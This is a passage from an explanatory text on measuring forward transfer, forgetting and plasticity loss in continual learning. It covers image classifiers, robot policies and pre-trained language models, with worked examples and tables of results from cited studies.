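The right-hand side is the accuracy a network gains on task k by training on the earlier tasks' data at the same time. On task 2 it is 0.80 − 0.75 = 0.05. The sequential network got 0.03 of this gain and missed 0.02. One score measures the part it got and the other measures the part it missed, and both are positive whenever the sequential network's accuracy falls between the two references. Calling the missed part negative transfer is then misleading, because the earlier tasks did help.

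Intransigence can also be negative when the earlier task lowers accuracy on the second. Suppose two tasks conflict, so that a joint network scores only 0.70 on the second while a network trained on it alone scores 0.75. A sequential network that scores 0.72 has an intransigence of −0.02, which Chaudhry and colleagues would interpret as positive forward transfer, although it scores three points lower than the network trained on the second task alone.

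The two scores agree only on task 4. The network scored 0.82 on it, below both the joint network and the single-task network, so the earlier tasks hurt its performance by either standard. The zero-shot score, however, is highest on this task.

The single-task reference is the right one for measuring whether earlier tasks helped. Intransigence instead measures how much accuracy the network lost by not having the old data when it learned the new task. Pan and colleagues' results allow a rough version of both comparisons. FROMP averaged about 78.4% on tasks it had just learned, compared with 73.6% for separate networks and 78.1% for one network trained on all six tasks at once. It therefore gained about as much from the earlier tasks as joint training did.

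### Finding the cause of a negative score

A negative after-training score shows that the network would have learned the task better without its earlier training, but not why. The cause could be the method's protection of old tasks, a shortage of free capacity, unhelpful features from earlier tasks, or a general loss of the ability to learn. Each possible cause can be tested with its own control run.

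| Possible cause | Control run | Result that points to it |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-forgetting constraint | Go back to the network saved before the task and train it again with the constraint switched off | Accuracy rises to the single-task reference |
| Lack of free capacity | Repeat the sequence with a wider network, and widen the single-task network too | The gap shrinks although the constraint is still on |
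| Interference from earlier tasks | Replace the earlier tasks with others, keeping the number of updates the same | The gap depends on which tasks came before |
| Plasticity loss | After every task, train a copy of the network on one fixed extra task | Accuracy on the extra task falls as the sequence gets longer, whatever the earlier tasks were |

Before running any of them, it is worth repeating the original run with several random seeds, because two runs of the same network can easily differ by three points, which is the gap on task 4 in the invented example.

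**Switching off the constraint** is the control that needs the least computation, since it repeats only one task. Chaudhry and colleagues point out that a network heavily regularised towards its old tasks forgets less but has high intransigence. If the network in the example reaches 0.85 on task 4 without the penalty, the penalty accounts for the loss. For a replay method, the control run should use as many new examples as the original run, because stored examples normally take up part of each training batch.

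In the plasticity stream of CTrL, four small tasks come before a large unrelated one. Elastic weight consolidation lost 43 points on the last task, while plain sequential training, which has no constraint, lost 15. So roughly 28 points of the loss came from the constraint, and the other 15 had some other cause.

Widening the network is necessary because switching off the constraint also closes the gap when the network lacks capacity, by letting it overwrite the weights that old tasks were using. If a wider network closes the gap with the constraint still on, the original network had too little capacity. The penalty strength needs retuning at the new width, or the control will change both the capacity and the effective strength of the constraint.

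The joint reference gives an early hint about capacity without extra training. In the invented example, the joint network reaches 0.86 on task 4 with the same number of weights, so a network of this size can learn task 4 along with the other three. If the sequential network still ran out of capacity, its method used that capacity inefficiently. Chaudhry and colleagues suggest another sign, a strong trade-off between forgetting and intransigence, where one falls only as the other rises. They take this to mean that the capacity is either full or badly used. Widening the network doesn't fully separate these two explanations, since an inefficient method also benefits from more capacity.

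FROMP's −1.9 on permuted digits could be due to its network, which had only two hidden layers of 100 units for ten tasks, or to its penalty on changing old outputs.

**Replacing the earlier tasks** tests for interference, in which features learned on the old tasks lead the network to a worse solution on the new one. Related tasks can interfere as well as unrelated ones. Lee and colleagues' student networks got stuck on the second task after learning a related one, so the replacements should include several levels of similarity.

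Some methods try to avoid interference by learning which connections each task should reuse. In *Bayesian Structure Adaptation for Continual Learning*, Kumar, Chatterjee and Rai (2019) train a network that selects a subset of its connections for each task, and these subsets may overlap. Tasks that distinguished pairs of letters shared many more connections than permuted-digit tasks did. Kumar and colleagues' intuition is that a task makes more new connections when it has less in common with earlier tasks, and that this reduces negative transfer. The amount of sharing is consistent with this intuition but doesn't measure transfer, because a task could share few connections and still learn worse than it would alone. Performance dropped drastically when they forced all tasks to use the same connections.

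With this kind of method, the experimenter can run a more direct control by retraining on the new task without reusing any old connections. If accuracy rises, the old connections were lowering it. If accuracy falls, they were helping, and something else caused the negative score.

**Training on a fixed extra task** tests for plasticity loss, a decline in the network's ability to learn anything new. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates this decline in a network trained on 2,000 tasks in a row, each requiring it to tell two classes of ImageNet photographs apart. Accuracy on a new task, measured after training on it, reached 89% early in the sequence but fell to 77% by the 2,000th task, about the same as a linear model.

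The design of this experiment rules out the other three causes. The network had no constraint to protect old tasks, so it could overwrite them and could not run out of capacity. The pairs of classes were random, so the later tasks were on average no harder than the early ones and no less related to the tasks before them. Dohare and colleagues instead found changes in the network itself. More and more of its units gave the same output for every input, its weights grew, and its features became less varied. A unit whose output is always zero gets no error signal in training, so it can't recover by itself. They preserved the network's ability to learn by repeatedly giving new random weights to a small number of the least-used units.

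Plasticity loss may not appear in shorter sequences. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's plain network reached 78% on its first permuted-digit task and 82% on its 19th, so 20 tasks with one pass over 1,000 images each did not reduce its ability to learn. On CTrL's plasticity stream, plain training lost 15 points after only four earlier tasks, with many passes over the data. That drop could reflect interference or plasticity loss, and the published scores aren't enough to tell which.

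Training a copy of the network on the same extra task after each task in the sequence could separate interference from plasticity loss. Keeping the extra task fixed removes differences in difficulty, and using copies leaves the main run unchanged. Each copy gets a new head and the same training as a fresh network on the extra task. If accuracy on the extra task drops after one particular earlier task and then recovers, that task interfered. If accuracy declines steadily across several different task orders, the network is losing plasticity. Another check is to give the least-used units of the final network new random weights before it trains on the extra task. An improvement would point to plasticity loss, since the data stay the same.

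## Measuring forward transfer by how easily the new task is learned

Two networks can reach the same final accuracy on a task even if one learns it much faster, so a score taken only after training doesn't show the difference. On Split CIFAR-100, for example, features frozen after the first task gave a network a head start on each new task, but the advantage was gone by the end of training.

The same transfer can count as positive when measured by learning speed and negative when measured by final accuracy. Shan and colleagues found that, for nearly every pair of tasks they tried, a network's error on a neuroscience task fell faster if it had first trained on another task than if it started from scratch. The exceptions were tasks in which the network had to remember a direction. If the network had first learned a task with no memory phase, its error on the memory task dropped quickly but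 sometimes levelled off slightly above the error of a network trained from scratch.

Researchers have two main ways to measure how easily a network learns a new task. One uses the whole learning curve, and the other uses a small classifier trained on a few examples.

### The area between two learning curves

Wołczyk, Pascanu and colleagues (2021), in *Continual World*, compare learning curves on a benchmark where a simulated robot arm learns tasks such as using a hammer, closing a tap and pushing objects. Each task gets one million training steps, and they test the robot's success rate throughout. Let AUC be the average success rate over those steps, which is the area under the learning curve, and let AUC_b be the same average for a network trained on this task alone. Then

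learning-curve forward transfer = (AUC − AUC_b) / (1 − AUC_b)

The denominator is the largest possible gain, because the area cannot exceed 1. A network that succeeds from the first step therefore gets the best score, 1. The worst score depends on the reference. For example, if AUC_b is 0.90, a network that never succeeds scores −9.

Suppose the sequential network has an area of 0.70 on one task and the reference has 0.60, so the score is 0.10 / 0.40 = +0.25. On another task the areas are 0.85 and 0.90, and the score is −0.05 / 0.10 = −0.50. The second gap is half as wide as the first, but its score is twice as large in magnitude.

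The reason is easier to see if each curve jumps straight from 0 to 100% success. An area of 0.60 then means the reference took 400,000 steps, and 0.70 means the sequential network took 300,000, a quarter fewer. On the second task, the reference took 100,000 steps and the sequential network took 150,000, or 50% more. For curves of this shape, the score is the share of the reference's training time that the earlier tasks saved. Real curves rise gradually and may level off below 100%, so this reading is only approximate.

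A strong reference can also determine the sign of the average. The two scores average −0.125, although the sequential network's mean area (0.775) is larger than the reference's (0.75). Putting the mean areas into the formula instead gives +0.10. Wołczyk and colleagues avoided tasks that are trivial for the reference, where the denominator would be zero, but a nearly trivial task can still dominate the average. They also acknowledge that the score depends on the learning algorithm's settings. A table of both areas for each task shows where a large negative score comes from.

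A network can get the same area by learning early or by reaching a high final success rate. A network that succeeds 70% of the time throughout training has an area of 0.70, and so does one that jumps from 0% to 100% after 300,000 of 1,000,000 steps. If a network learns faster than the reference at first but levels off lower, its score can be positive with short training and negative with long training.

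Chaudhry, Ranzato and colleagues had earlier proposed a simpler score, the learning curve area, which averages accuracy over the first few steps of learning without subtracting a reference. Inamdar, Milenia and colleagues (2026) object in *Re-evaluating Continual Learning with Few-Shot Adaptation* that the learning curve area measures average performance, not speed. Their alternative, SAUCE, rescales each network's error so that its worst value is 1 and its best is 0, then takes the area under the rescaled curve as the number of training examples grows. Lower scores mean faster adaptation.

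The rescaling discards how much the network improved. Suppose one network's error falls from 0.50 to 0.48 with the first example and then stays there, while another's falls steadily from 0.50 to 0.10 over ten examples. The first scores about 0.05 and the second 0.50, and lower is better, so the network that learned almost nothing looks far more adaptable. This may be part of why Inamdar and colleagues' replay methods did very well after a few examples but had poor SAUCE scores. The score should be reported with the accuracy after the last example.

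### A temporary classifier on frozen features

A learning curve comes from the continual learner's own training. If its method restrains changes to the weights, the restraint can slow learning even when the features are excellent. Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, in *Is forgetting less a good inductive bias for forward transfer?*, remove the restraint from the test with a probe:

1. After the network has trained on task j, freeze a copy of its shared layers.
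2. Draw k training examples per class from task j+1.
3. Train a new linear classifier on the frozen features of those examples.
4. Measure the classifier's accuracy on the whole test set of task j+1.
5. Discard the classifier and let the original network train on task j+1 as usual.

The probe forward transfer is the average of these accuracies over all tasks but the first. With five classes and k = 5, the classifier trains on only 25 images, so its accuracy depends heavily on what the shared layers learned from earlier tasks. Chen and colleagues repeated the test with several values of k, from 5 up to 40 or 100.

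Scores that subtract no reference can rank methods that start from the same weights and learn the same sequence, but they don't show whether the earlier tasks helped at all. *In Two Minds about Lifelong Learning* (Smith, Kuhlmann and colleagues, 2026) subtracts the accuracy of a probe on an untrained network. Its methods learned without task labels, but the table, which gives the range across methods, shows why the subtraction matters in any setting.

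| Sequence | Probe on untrained network | Probe after earlier tasks | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split MNIST | 97.2% | 91.5–98.7% | −5.7 to +1.5 |
| Split Fashion-MNIST | 84.5% | 95.6–97.3% | +11.1 to +12.8 |
| Split CIFAR-100 | 18.5% | 52.7–70.8% | +34.2 to +52.3 |

A linear classifier on random features already separates the digits almost perfectly, and earlier tasks often made the features slightly worse. Without that reference, the digits would seem to show the most transfer.

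An untrained reference can also be too weak. For the CIFAR-100 sequence, Smith and colleagues ran their baselines with early layers pretrained on CIFAR-10. If the untrained reference had random weights in those layers too, part of the gain of 34 points or more came from CIFAR-10 rather than the earlier tasks. Using a probe on the network as it stood before the first task as the reference would avoid this.

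The measures can differ on one task, as in the invented run. On task 4, the sequential network has a learning-curve area of 0.78, compared with 0.76 for the single-task reference. A probe with five examples per class scores 0.74 on the sequential network's features and 0.62 on an untrained network's.

| Measure on task 4 | Sequential network | Reference | Forward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 0.53 | 0.50 | +0.03 |
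| Probe, reference subtracted | 0.74 | 0.62 | +0.12 |
| Learning curve | 0.78 | 0.76 | +0.08 |
| After training | 0.82 | 0.85 | −0.03 |

The earlier tasks gave the network useful features and a faster start, but it still performed worse at the end of training than a network trained on task 4 alone. Without a reference, the probe score would be 0.74. With separate heads, the zero-shot score is only noise.

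### Forgetting less and learning more slowly

Researchers using these measures disagreed about whether preventing forgetting helps or hinders later learning. Wołczyk and colleagues trained a robot on ten tasks in sequence, then on the same ten again, with a separate head for each of the 20. They ran every method with 20 random seeds. In the table, final success is the average success over all tasks at the end, and forgetting is the average drop in success on each task since the robot finished training on it.

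| Method | Final success | Forgetting | Learning-curve forward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sequential training | 0.05 | 0.73 | +0.20 |
| A-GEM | 0.07 | 0.71 | +0.13 |
| PackNet | 0.80 | 0.00 | +0.19 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 0.60 | 0.02 | −0.17 |
| VCL | 0.48 | 0.01 | −0.49 |
| MAS | 0.51 | 0.00 | −0.52 |
| Equal penalty on all weights (L2) | 0.43 | 0.02 | −0.71 |
| Perfect Memory | 0.12 | 0.07 | −1.34 |

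Elastic weight consolidation, VCL, MAS and L2 all penalise moving away from the old weights but differ in how they determine which weights matter. All four nearly eliminated forgetting but learned new tasks more slowly than a fresh network. Plain sequential training learned faster than a fresh network but forgot almost everything. Wołczyk and colleagues conclude that many methods trade forward transfer for less forgetting.

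The other rows complicate this conclusion. PackNet, a parameter-isolation method that prunes the network after each task and freezes the weights it keeps, forgot nothing and learned new tasks about as fast as plain sequential training. Perfect Memory, which stores all the old experience and keeps training on it, forgot little, but mostly because it had learned little.

Results on the benchmark also give evidence that forgetting reduces forward transfer. Wołczyk and colleagues measured transfer between every pair of tasks and calculated that a learner that always benefited from the most helpful earlier task would score 0.46, more than twice the best method's score. Plain sequential training averaged 0.32 on the first ten tasks but only 0.08 when the same ten were repeated, although a network that remembered them should have learned them faster. In sequences of three tasks where the first helped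 with the third, an interfering task in between reduced the benefit.

A later study by the same group, *Disentangling Transfer in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2022), suggests that a weight penalty need not make learning slower than from scratch. By default, the robot moves at random for its first 10,000 steps on each task, even if it has already learned something useful. Wołczyk, Pascanu and colleagues instead tried each earlier policy on the new task and used the best one to collect this experience. With elastic weight consolidation, this raised forward transfer from −0.14 to +0.28 while the weight penalty stayed in place. Part of the gain probably depends on remembering, since an old policy can guide the robot only if the network still has it.

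Their best combination, ClonEx-SAC, also trains the network to reproduce its old actions on stored examples. It reached 87% final success, compared with 80% for PackNet, and raised forward transfer from 0.18 to 0.54. With the better way of exploring, the estimate based on the most helpful earlier task rose to 0.55, which the method nearly matched. On the ten-task sequence, reproducing old actions without the better way of exploring gave a forward transfer of 0.41, compared with 0.31 for plain sequential training. On these tasks, a method can therefore forget much less than plain training and still learn new tasks faster.

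### Forgetting less and having better features

Chen and colleagues accept that constrained methods can learn a new task more slowly, but attribute this to the constraint on training for that task. They predict that the features of a network that forgets less should be more useful for new tasks, and they test this with the probe.

They used six image benchmarks and seven approaches with a large network, ResNet-50, and ran everything five times. One approach trained a separate model for each task. The other six kept training one model:

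- plain sequential training;
- linear probing followed by fine-tuning, which fits the new head before training the whole network;
- experience replay with a small store of old examples;
- A-GEM;
- multitask training on the new task and all the old data;
- FOMAML, which also uses all the old data and looks for weights that adapt to a task in a few updates.

They then computed the rank correlation between how little a network forgot and how well its features performed in the probe. A value of 1 means the two orderings agree exactly. The table gives the range over k = 5, 10 and 20.

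| Benchmark | Tasks | Random initial weights | Pre-trained on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split CIFAR-100 | 20 tasks of 5 classes | 0.88–0.92 | 0.86–0.88 |
| Split ImageNet | 100 tasks of 10 classes | 0.79–0.85 | Not run |
| CLEAR10 | 10 years of photographs, 10 classes | 0.65–0.73 | 0.37–0.64 |
| Split CIFAR-10 | 5 tasks of 2 classes | 0.56–0.65 | 0.58–0.68 |
| CLEAR100 | 10 years of photographs, 100 classes | 0.53–0.59 | 0.80–0.83 |
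| CIFAR-100 superclasses | 5 tasks of 20 classes | 0.30–0.40 | 0.16–0.62 |

Less forgetting correlated with better features on every benchmark, though only weakly on the superclass benchmark, where each task has one class from each of 20 broad groups, such as one kind of flower and one kind of fish, so the tasks closely resemble each other. When Chen and colleagues used the k examples to train the whole network instead of just a new classifier, the superclass correlations fell to between 0.16 and 0.28 for random initial weights, and none was statistically significant. Results on the other benchmarks changed little.

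Accuracy just after training would not have revealed the pattern. On Split CIFAR-100 with random initial weights, the average drop in accuracy on old tasks ranged from 3 points for FOMAML to 26 for plain sequential training, but all five methods averaged between 81.0% and 82.4% on tasks they had just learned. On Split ImageNet, though, replay forgot half as much as plain sequential training but was 2.5 points less accurate on new tasks, a small tradeoff of the kind Wołczyk and colleagues describe.

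Linear probing followed by fine-tuning was an exception to the pattern when the networks started from ImageNet weights. On Split CIFAR-10 it lost 3.4 points on old tasks, compared with 1.4 for FOMAML, but its features did better than FOMAML's in the probe. Chen and colleagues found that it had kept more of its accuracy on ImageNet, and they count this as remembering earlier knowledge too. That is reasonable, but they extended the definition of forgetting after seeing the exception. The method also used a learning rate ten times smaller than the others, so its features probably changed less from the pre-trained ones. In that case it did better in the probe because it preserved ImageNet features, not because it built up knowledge from the sequence.

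As a mechanism, they propose that networks which forget less keep more diverse features, with the classes further apart. The correlation between forgetting and their diversity score is about 0.8 on CLEAR100 and Split ImageNet. But on Split CIFAR-100, where forgetting and the probe agree best, it is only 0.31 and not statistically significant, so diversity can't be the whole explanation.

### Is less forgetting the cause?

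The two methods that tended to forget least, multitask training and FOMAML, had access to all the old data. Training on many tasks at once may have given them better features, with less forgetting as a side effect. Hess, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting, plasticity, and co-observation*, tested whether training on old and new data together has a benefit of its own. They split CIFAR-100 and a 100-class subset of ImageNet into four random parts and trained a network on each part in turn. They saved a copy of the network after each part, and at the end they trained one linear classifier on the features of all the copies. Such an ensemble can't forget, but its networks never train on data from two parts together.

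The ensemble beat plain sequential training but always did worse than a network trained at each stage on all the data so far. This held for networks trained with labels and for two methods that learn without them. On the ImageNet subset, replay matched the ensemble when it stored about 15% of the old examples, and storing 30% closed half of the remaining gap to the network trained on all the data. The ensemble only approximates a single network that never forgets, since its copies can't build on each other after they are saved. But the result is a reason to doubt that the advantage of multitask training and FOMAML comes from remembering alone.

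The correlations also have a statistical weakness. They pool individual runs, so five runs of one method count as five pieces of evidence about how methods differ. With only five or six approaches per benchmark, one or two of them can produce most of a correlation. Chen and colleagues tested methods that penalise weight changes only in a small experiment, using a smaller network on the five tasks of Split CIFAR-10. Elastic weight consolidation lost 22.0 points on old tasks, compared with 32.1 for plain training, and its ten-example probe scored 74.3%, compared with 71.6%. The difference is in the predicted direction, but each accuracy is uncertain by about two points.

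A better test of cause changes only the forgetting, which Hess, Verwimp and colleagues did with the ensemble in their 2023 study. They trained a network on 19 tasks of five classes and tested its features on a 20th task that it never trained on. The ensemble consists of copies from the same kind of sequential training, so it had seen no more data than the final network. Its probe accuracy on the 20th task was 36.5 points above an untrained network's, compared with 24.9 for the final network. Forgetting therefore makes features less useful for new tasks. The ensemble has many more features, but the conclusion held after the researchers reduced it to the original number of features.

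A method for preventing forgetting doesn't necessarily make a network's representations more useful. Hess, Verwimp and colleagues ran four such methods on the same sequence of tasks. The second column gives probe accuracy on each task just after the network trained on it, and the last column gives the gain on the unseen task over an untrained network.

| Method | Accuracy on new tasks | Gain on the unseen task, in points |
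|---|---|---|
| Plain sequential training | 86.0% | 24.9 |
| Ensemble of saved copies | 86.4% | 36.5 |
| Learning without Forgetting | 85.2% | 32.1 |
| MAS | 79.2% | 25.9 |
| Experience replay | 81.5% | 24.7 |
| PackNet | 79.2% | 19.5 |

Replay and MAS forgot less than plain training, but their features were no better for the unseen task, probably because they learned each task less well to begin with. PackNet forgot nothing but had the least useful features, perhaps because each task's features were so specific to it. Learning without Forgetting, which trains the network to keep its old outputs on the new images, gained the most of the four and lost the least performance on new tasks.

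These results suggest that the probe can't fully separate the benefit of remembering from the effect of the constraint. It removes the constraint from the test on the new task, but the features it tests still come from constrained training on the earlier ones. If a penalty made the network learn less on tasks 1 to 5, a probe for task 6 will show the effect. Chen and colleagues are right that remembering useful features helps, but the methods for remembering often limit new learning, as Wołczyk and colleagues point out.

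More recent evidence is also mixed. Inamdar and colleagues let networks adapt to future tasks with up to ten examples and tested them after every task. Accuracy on the task just learned was roughly the same for all methods, but accuracy after ten examples of a future task differed considerably. Plain sequential training remained highly competitive on future tasks, even though its accuracy on old tasks was often close to random. Elastic weight consolidation did well on five short digit tasks but got steadily worse at learning new tasks over sequences of 20 tasks.

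Hess, Verwimp and colleagues found that a network can still build up general features while forgetting what was specific to its old tasks, which is probably why plain training does well on new tasks. *What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?* (2025) reproduces this forgetting on Split CIFAR-100, where a probe's accuracy on the fifth task quickly fell back to its level before the network trained on that task.

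In Smith and colleagues' results, the relationship between forgetting and probe gain depends on the benchmark. On Split CIFAR-100, ranking their seven methods by forgetting and by probe gain gives a correlation of 0.89, almost the same as Chen and colleagues found. The two methods with the best features were also about 13 times larger than the rest, so size could explain part of the correlation. On Split Fashion-MNIST, plain training forgot 79 points and Smith and colleagues' own method forgot 11, but the two had similar probe gains of 11.1 and 12.0 points.

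The two sides of the dispute also measured different things. A learning curve shows how fast the continual learner picks up the next task under the constraint, which matters for a robot that must keep its old skills while it learns. A probe shows what someone else could do with a copy of the network. Chen and colleagues have in mind large pre-trained models that many users will adapt to tasks nobody knows in advance, and those users have no reason to keep the constraint.

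The probe may not work at all for robot tasks like those in Continual World. The learning algorithm that Wołczyk and colleagues used in their 2022 study trains an actor, which chooses the movements, and a critic, which estimates the future reward. When they carried the critic over from one task to the next and let it keep training, forward transfer averaged +0.20 over 100 pairs of tasks. When they froze everything in the critic except its head, the average was −1.29 and every pair was negative. The earlier learning helped only as a starting point for further training, a benefit that a classifier on frozen features can't detect.

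Neither side used the other's measure. A direct comparison would run the same methods on the same sequence, with the same access to old data, and record both scores for every task. It would also include the control run with the constraint switched off, to show whether slow learning comes from the constraint or from the network's state after earlier training.

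## Measuring transfer in pre-trained language models and robot policies

Most networks in the experiments so far started from random weights, so nearly all their abilities came from training on the task sequence. A large language model can already summarize, translate and answer questions before its first task. This changes the reference scores for forward transfer, and the model can also forget abilities that the accuracy matrix doesn't record.

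### New reference scores

Suppose the next task is to sort news articles by topic. A classifier with an untrained head for this task performs at chance. A pre-trained language model can answer in text when given an instruction that lists the topics, so it may sort many articles correctly before any training on the task. The untrained reference is therefore the pre-trained model's accuracy before the sequence starts. The instruction also identifies the task, so these sequences resemble task-incremental learning even when the method gets no task number.

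A pre-trained model can show real zero-shot forward transfer, which can be negative. If the invented matrix came from a pre-trained model that initially scored 0.60 on each task, accuracies of 0.52, 0.50 and 0.53 just before training on the later tasks would give a score of −0.083, meaning that the earlier tasks had made the model worse at the later ones.

For a pre-trained model, the single-task reference is the same model fine-tuned (trained further) on one task alone. A reference trained from random weights would do much worse on most language tasks, so comparing against it would mostly measure the benefit of pre-training. Many studies use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the pre-trained weights and trains only small added matrices. In those studies, the reference should be trained with the same kind of added matrices.

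In *CoDe-LoRA*, Liu, Fang and He (2026) found large zero-shot transfer in T5, an older Google language model, on a sequence of text-classification tasks. They used O-LoRA, which limits forgetting by penalizing overlap between the weight changes for a new task and those for earlier tasks. Average forward transfer to the next task was 43.7 points with the penalty and 49.5 without it. The data, training schedule and random seed were the same, so the penalty probably reduced transfer by about six points, although we can't tell from one seed how much this varies.

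Some of those 40 or more points may come from learning the answer format. T5 may not reply with one of the listed labels at first, and training on any classification task can teach it to. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning*, measured only 1.65 points for plain sequential training of Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, which Meta had already trained to follow instructions. The tasks differed too, so the comparison is only suggestive. An experimenter can remove the effect of the answer format by treating the allowed label with the highest probability as each model's answer.

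### One run, two forward transfer scores

Liu, Yu and colleagues scored the same runs against both references. Their six tasks were detecting anger in tweets, naming the emotion in a text, sorting news by topic, judging whether one sentence follows from another, summarizing an article in one sentence and writing a headline. Each task had 2,000 training and 200 test examples. The table gives averages over three seeds, in points.

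| Method | Final average | Zero-shot forward transfer | After-training forward transfer | BWT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sequential training | 55.21 | +1.65 | +1.76 | −2.11 |
| Replay | 55.61 | +0.35 | +0.46 | −0.07 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 55.42 | −0.06 | +1.97 | −2.11 |
| Several LoRA modules with a router | 53.42 | +0.46 | +0.93 | −3.27 |

Elastic weight consolidation has the best after-training score and the worst zero-shot score. Learning the earlier tasks didn't improve the model's accuracy on a new task before training on it, but after training the model was about two points better than one trained only on that task. With 200 test examples, a single accuracy near 55% has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so the sign of such small scores is uncertain even after averaging.

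The after-training score here is an average over all six tasks, including the first, where no earlier task could help. With that convention, the scores have to add up:

final average − average of the single-task models = after-training forward transfer + (T − 1)/T × BWT

For plain sequential training, the right-hand side is 1.76 − 5/6 × 2.11, which is zero to two decimal places. The single-task models averaged 55.20 and the sequential model averaged 55.21. Training in sequence helped the model learn new tasks, but forgetting offset the gain by about the same amount. Readers can use this calculation to check any table that reports all four numbers.

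Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Models*, a survey of continual learning in language models, define forward transfer by mixing the two comparisons. They take accuracy on task i before training on it and subtract the accuracy of a model trained only on task i. With the earlier notation, where b[i] is the untrained reference and S[i] the single-task reference, the score for one task is

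R[i−1,i] − S[i] = (R[i−1,i] − b[i]) − (S[i] − b[i])

This is the zero-shot forward transfer minus the gain from ordinary training on the task. It is positive only if training on the earlier tasks improved the model's performance on task i more than training on task i itself would have. In the invented matrix, it is 0.017 − 0.317 = −0.30, although the zero-shot and after-training scores are both slightly positive.

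Chen, Sun and colleagues interpret a positive value as a sign that prior knowledge speeds up adaptation to new tasks, but the formula doesn't measure speed, because it uses the sequential model's accuracy before any training on the task. It can still rank methods on the same sequence, since they share S[i]. *Beyond Static Models* and *Continual Learning for Sequential Personalization of Small Language Models* (2026) both call their score forward transfer, but the second paper subtracts the starting model's accuracy. It also reports the gain from training on each task separately, which is easier to interpret than a score that combines the two.

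### TRACE

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *TRACE*, built a sequence of eight tasks for language models that already follow instructions. They wanted tasks that most models hadn't trained on, because earlier benchmarks used datasets that were common in instruction training. Each task has 5,000 training examples. The model

- judges the stance of Chinese social media posts;
- classifies statements from the US central bank as favouring higher or lower interest rates;
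- summarizes city council meetings;
- writes the next line of a Python program;
- answers school science questions;
- solves two kinds of arithmetic problem;
- simplifies German news articles.

According to *SAE-FD* (2026), the stance, interest-rate and arithmetic tasks are scored by exact match with the reference answer, the science task by only the first letter of the reply, and the code task by string similarity. Averaging these scores mixes units. A ten-point drop in string similarity may come from a slightly different variable name, whereas a ten-point drop in exact-match accuracy means that one answer in ten changed from right to wrong.

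TRACE reports the final average and BWT, but no forward transfer. Its BWT formula divides by the number of tasks, not by that number minus one, so subtracting BWT from the final average gives the average of the scores measured just after the model learned each task. The table shows this calculation for LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, a 2023 model from Meta.

| Method | Final average | BWT | Average just after learning |
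|---|---|---|---|
| No training, six examples in the prompt | 38.9 | – | – |
| Sequential training of all weights | 48.7 | −8.3 | 57.0 |
| Sequential training with LoRA | 12.7 | −45.7 | 58.4 |
| Replay of 10% of old data | 55.5 | +2.6 | 52.9 |

LoRA learned each task about as well as full training but forgot far more afterwards. Replay gave the highest final performance even though the model had initially learned each task less well.

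Some of the published results allow a rough estimate of forward transfer. With 500 training examples per task, models fine-tuned on single tasks averaged 57.6. The sequential model ended at 23.0 after an average loss of 19 points, so it had averaged about 42 on tasks right after learning them. That is roughly 16 points below the single-task models, which suggests that the earlier tasks made the later ones harder to learn. Any difference in training settings between the single-task and sequential runs would affect this estimate.

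Researchers still use TRACE with newer models. *Learning an Anchored Prompt Space for Continual Adaptation of Large Language Models* (2026) runs it on three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 and, like the original, reports only the average and BWT. Other benchmarks, including CITB, a stream of dialogue tasks, report forward transfer. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) lists CITB as also testing generalization to unseen tasks.

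### Ten medical tasks in eight orders

*MedCL-Bench* (Zeng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trains models on ten biomedical datasets for tasks including question answering, checking scientific claims, finding relations between drugs and sorting papers by topic. It runs each method in eight task orders, and the table averages the T5-base results over those orders. Adapters are small modules that each serve one task, so their backward transfer is zero by design, and the paper leaves that entry blank.

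| Method | Final average | BWT | Forward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sequential training | 28.5 | −46.1 | −25.7 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 48.1 | −26.3 | −25.7 |
| Replay | 60.3 | −10.7 | −25.6 |
| GEM | 70.9 | −4.3 | −25.2 |
| Adapters | 72.5 | – | −25.9 |
| Joint training | 76.1 | – | – |

The methods differ greatly in forgetting but very little in forward transfer. For any given task order, the forward transfer scores of the ten sequential methods are within 3.2 points of each other, and in seven of the eight orders they are within two points. Changing the order moves the score for plain training from −21 to −33. Zeng and colleagues conclude that forward transfer is limited, but the sign of the score depends on the reference accuracy. A fall of 33 points from the starting model's accuracy is possible only if that model averaged at least 33% before any training. Using a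 model trained on each task as the reference would give large negative scores even if the earlier tasks had done no harm. The scores would be easier to interpret alongside the untrained and single-task accuracies.

The choice of pre-trained model also changed the ranking of methods. In one task order with shorter training, T5-base averaged 68.8% with GEM and 23.2% with plain training. With Qwen-0.6B, GEM fell to 38.2% and plain training rose to 41.4%. Findings about which method limits forgetting may therefore hold only for the model tested.

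### Abilities from before the sequence

The accuracy matrix has a column only for each task in the sequence, so it doesn't measure losses in other abilities. Wang, Zhang and colleagues tested LLaMA-2-7B-Chat on six general benchmarks before and after training it on TRACE.

| General test | Before | After plain training | After replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of 57 subjects (MMLU) | 46.6 | 46.4 | 47.0 |
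| School maths problems (GSM8K) | 26.1 | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| Mixed reasoning (BBH) | 40.2 | 30.1 | 36.6 |
| Questions in 11 languages (TyDiQA) | 23.5 | 33.2 | 31.6 |
| Reading comprehension (BoolQ) | 70.6 | 77.9 | 75.8 |
| Everyday physical reasoning (PIQA) | 76.2 | 76.5 | 75.3 |

With replay, the model had a positive BWT on the eight tasks but lost nearly all its ability to solve school maths problems, because the stored examples protected its performance on the tasks they came from but not its maths ability. The average change over the six tests, which Wang, Zhang and colleagues call the General Ability Delta, was only −2.6 for plain training and −2.3 for replay, because gains in other languages and reading offset most of the loss in maths.

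Part of the loss may come from the model learning to skip the working, since TRACE's arithmetic tasks give only bare numbers as answers. When the researchers tested reasoning after every task, it improved after the science questions, whose answers include explanations, and declined after the others. When they added written reasoning to all the training examples, the model scored 12.7 points higher on the maths problems than after plain sequential training. But the test prompts already contained eight worked solutions, and these weren't enough to restore the ability. Briefly fine-tuning on a few worked solutions would show whether it returns quickly, much as a probe shows whether features survive when the output head no longer fits them.

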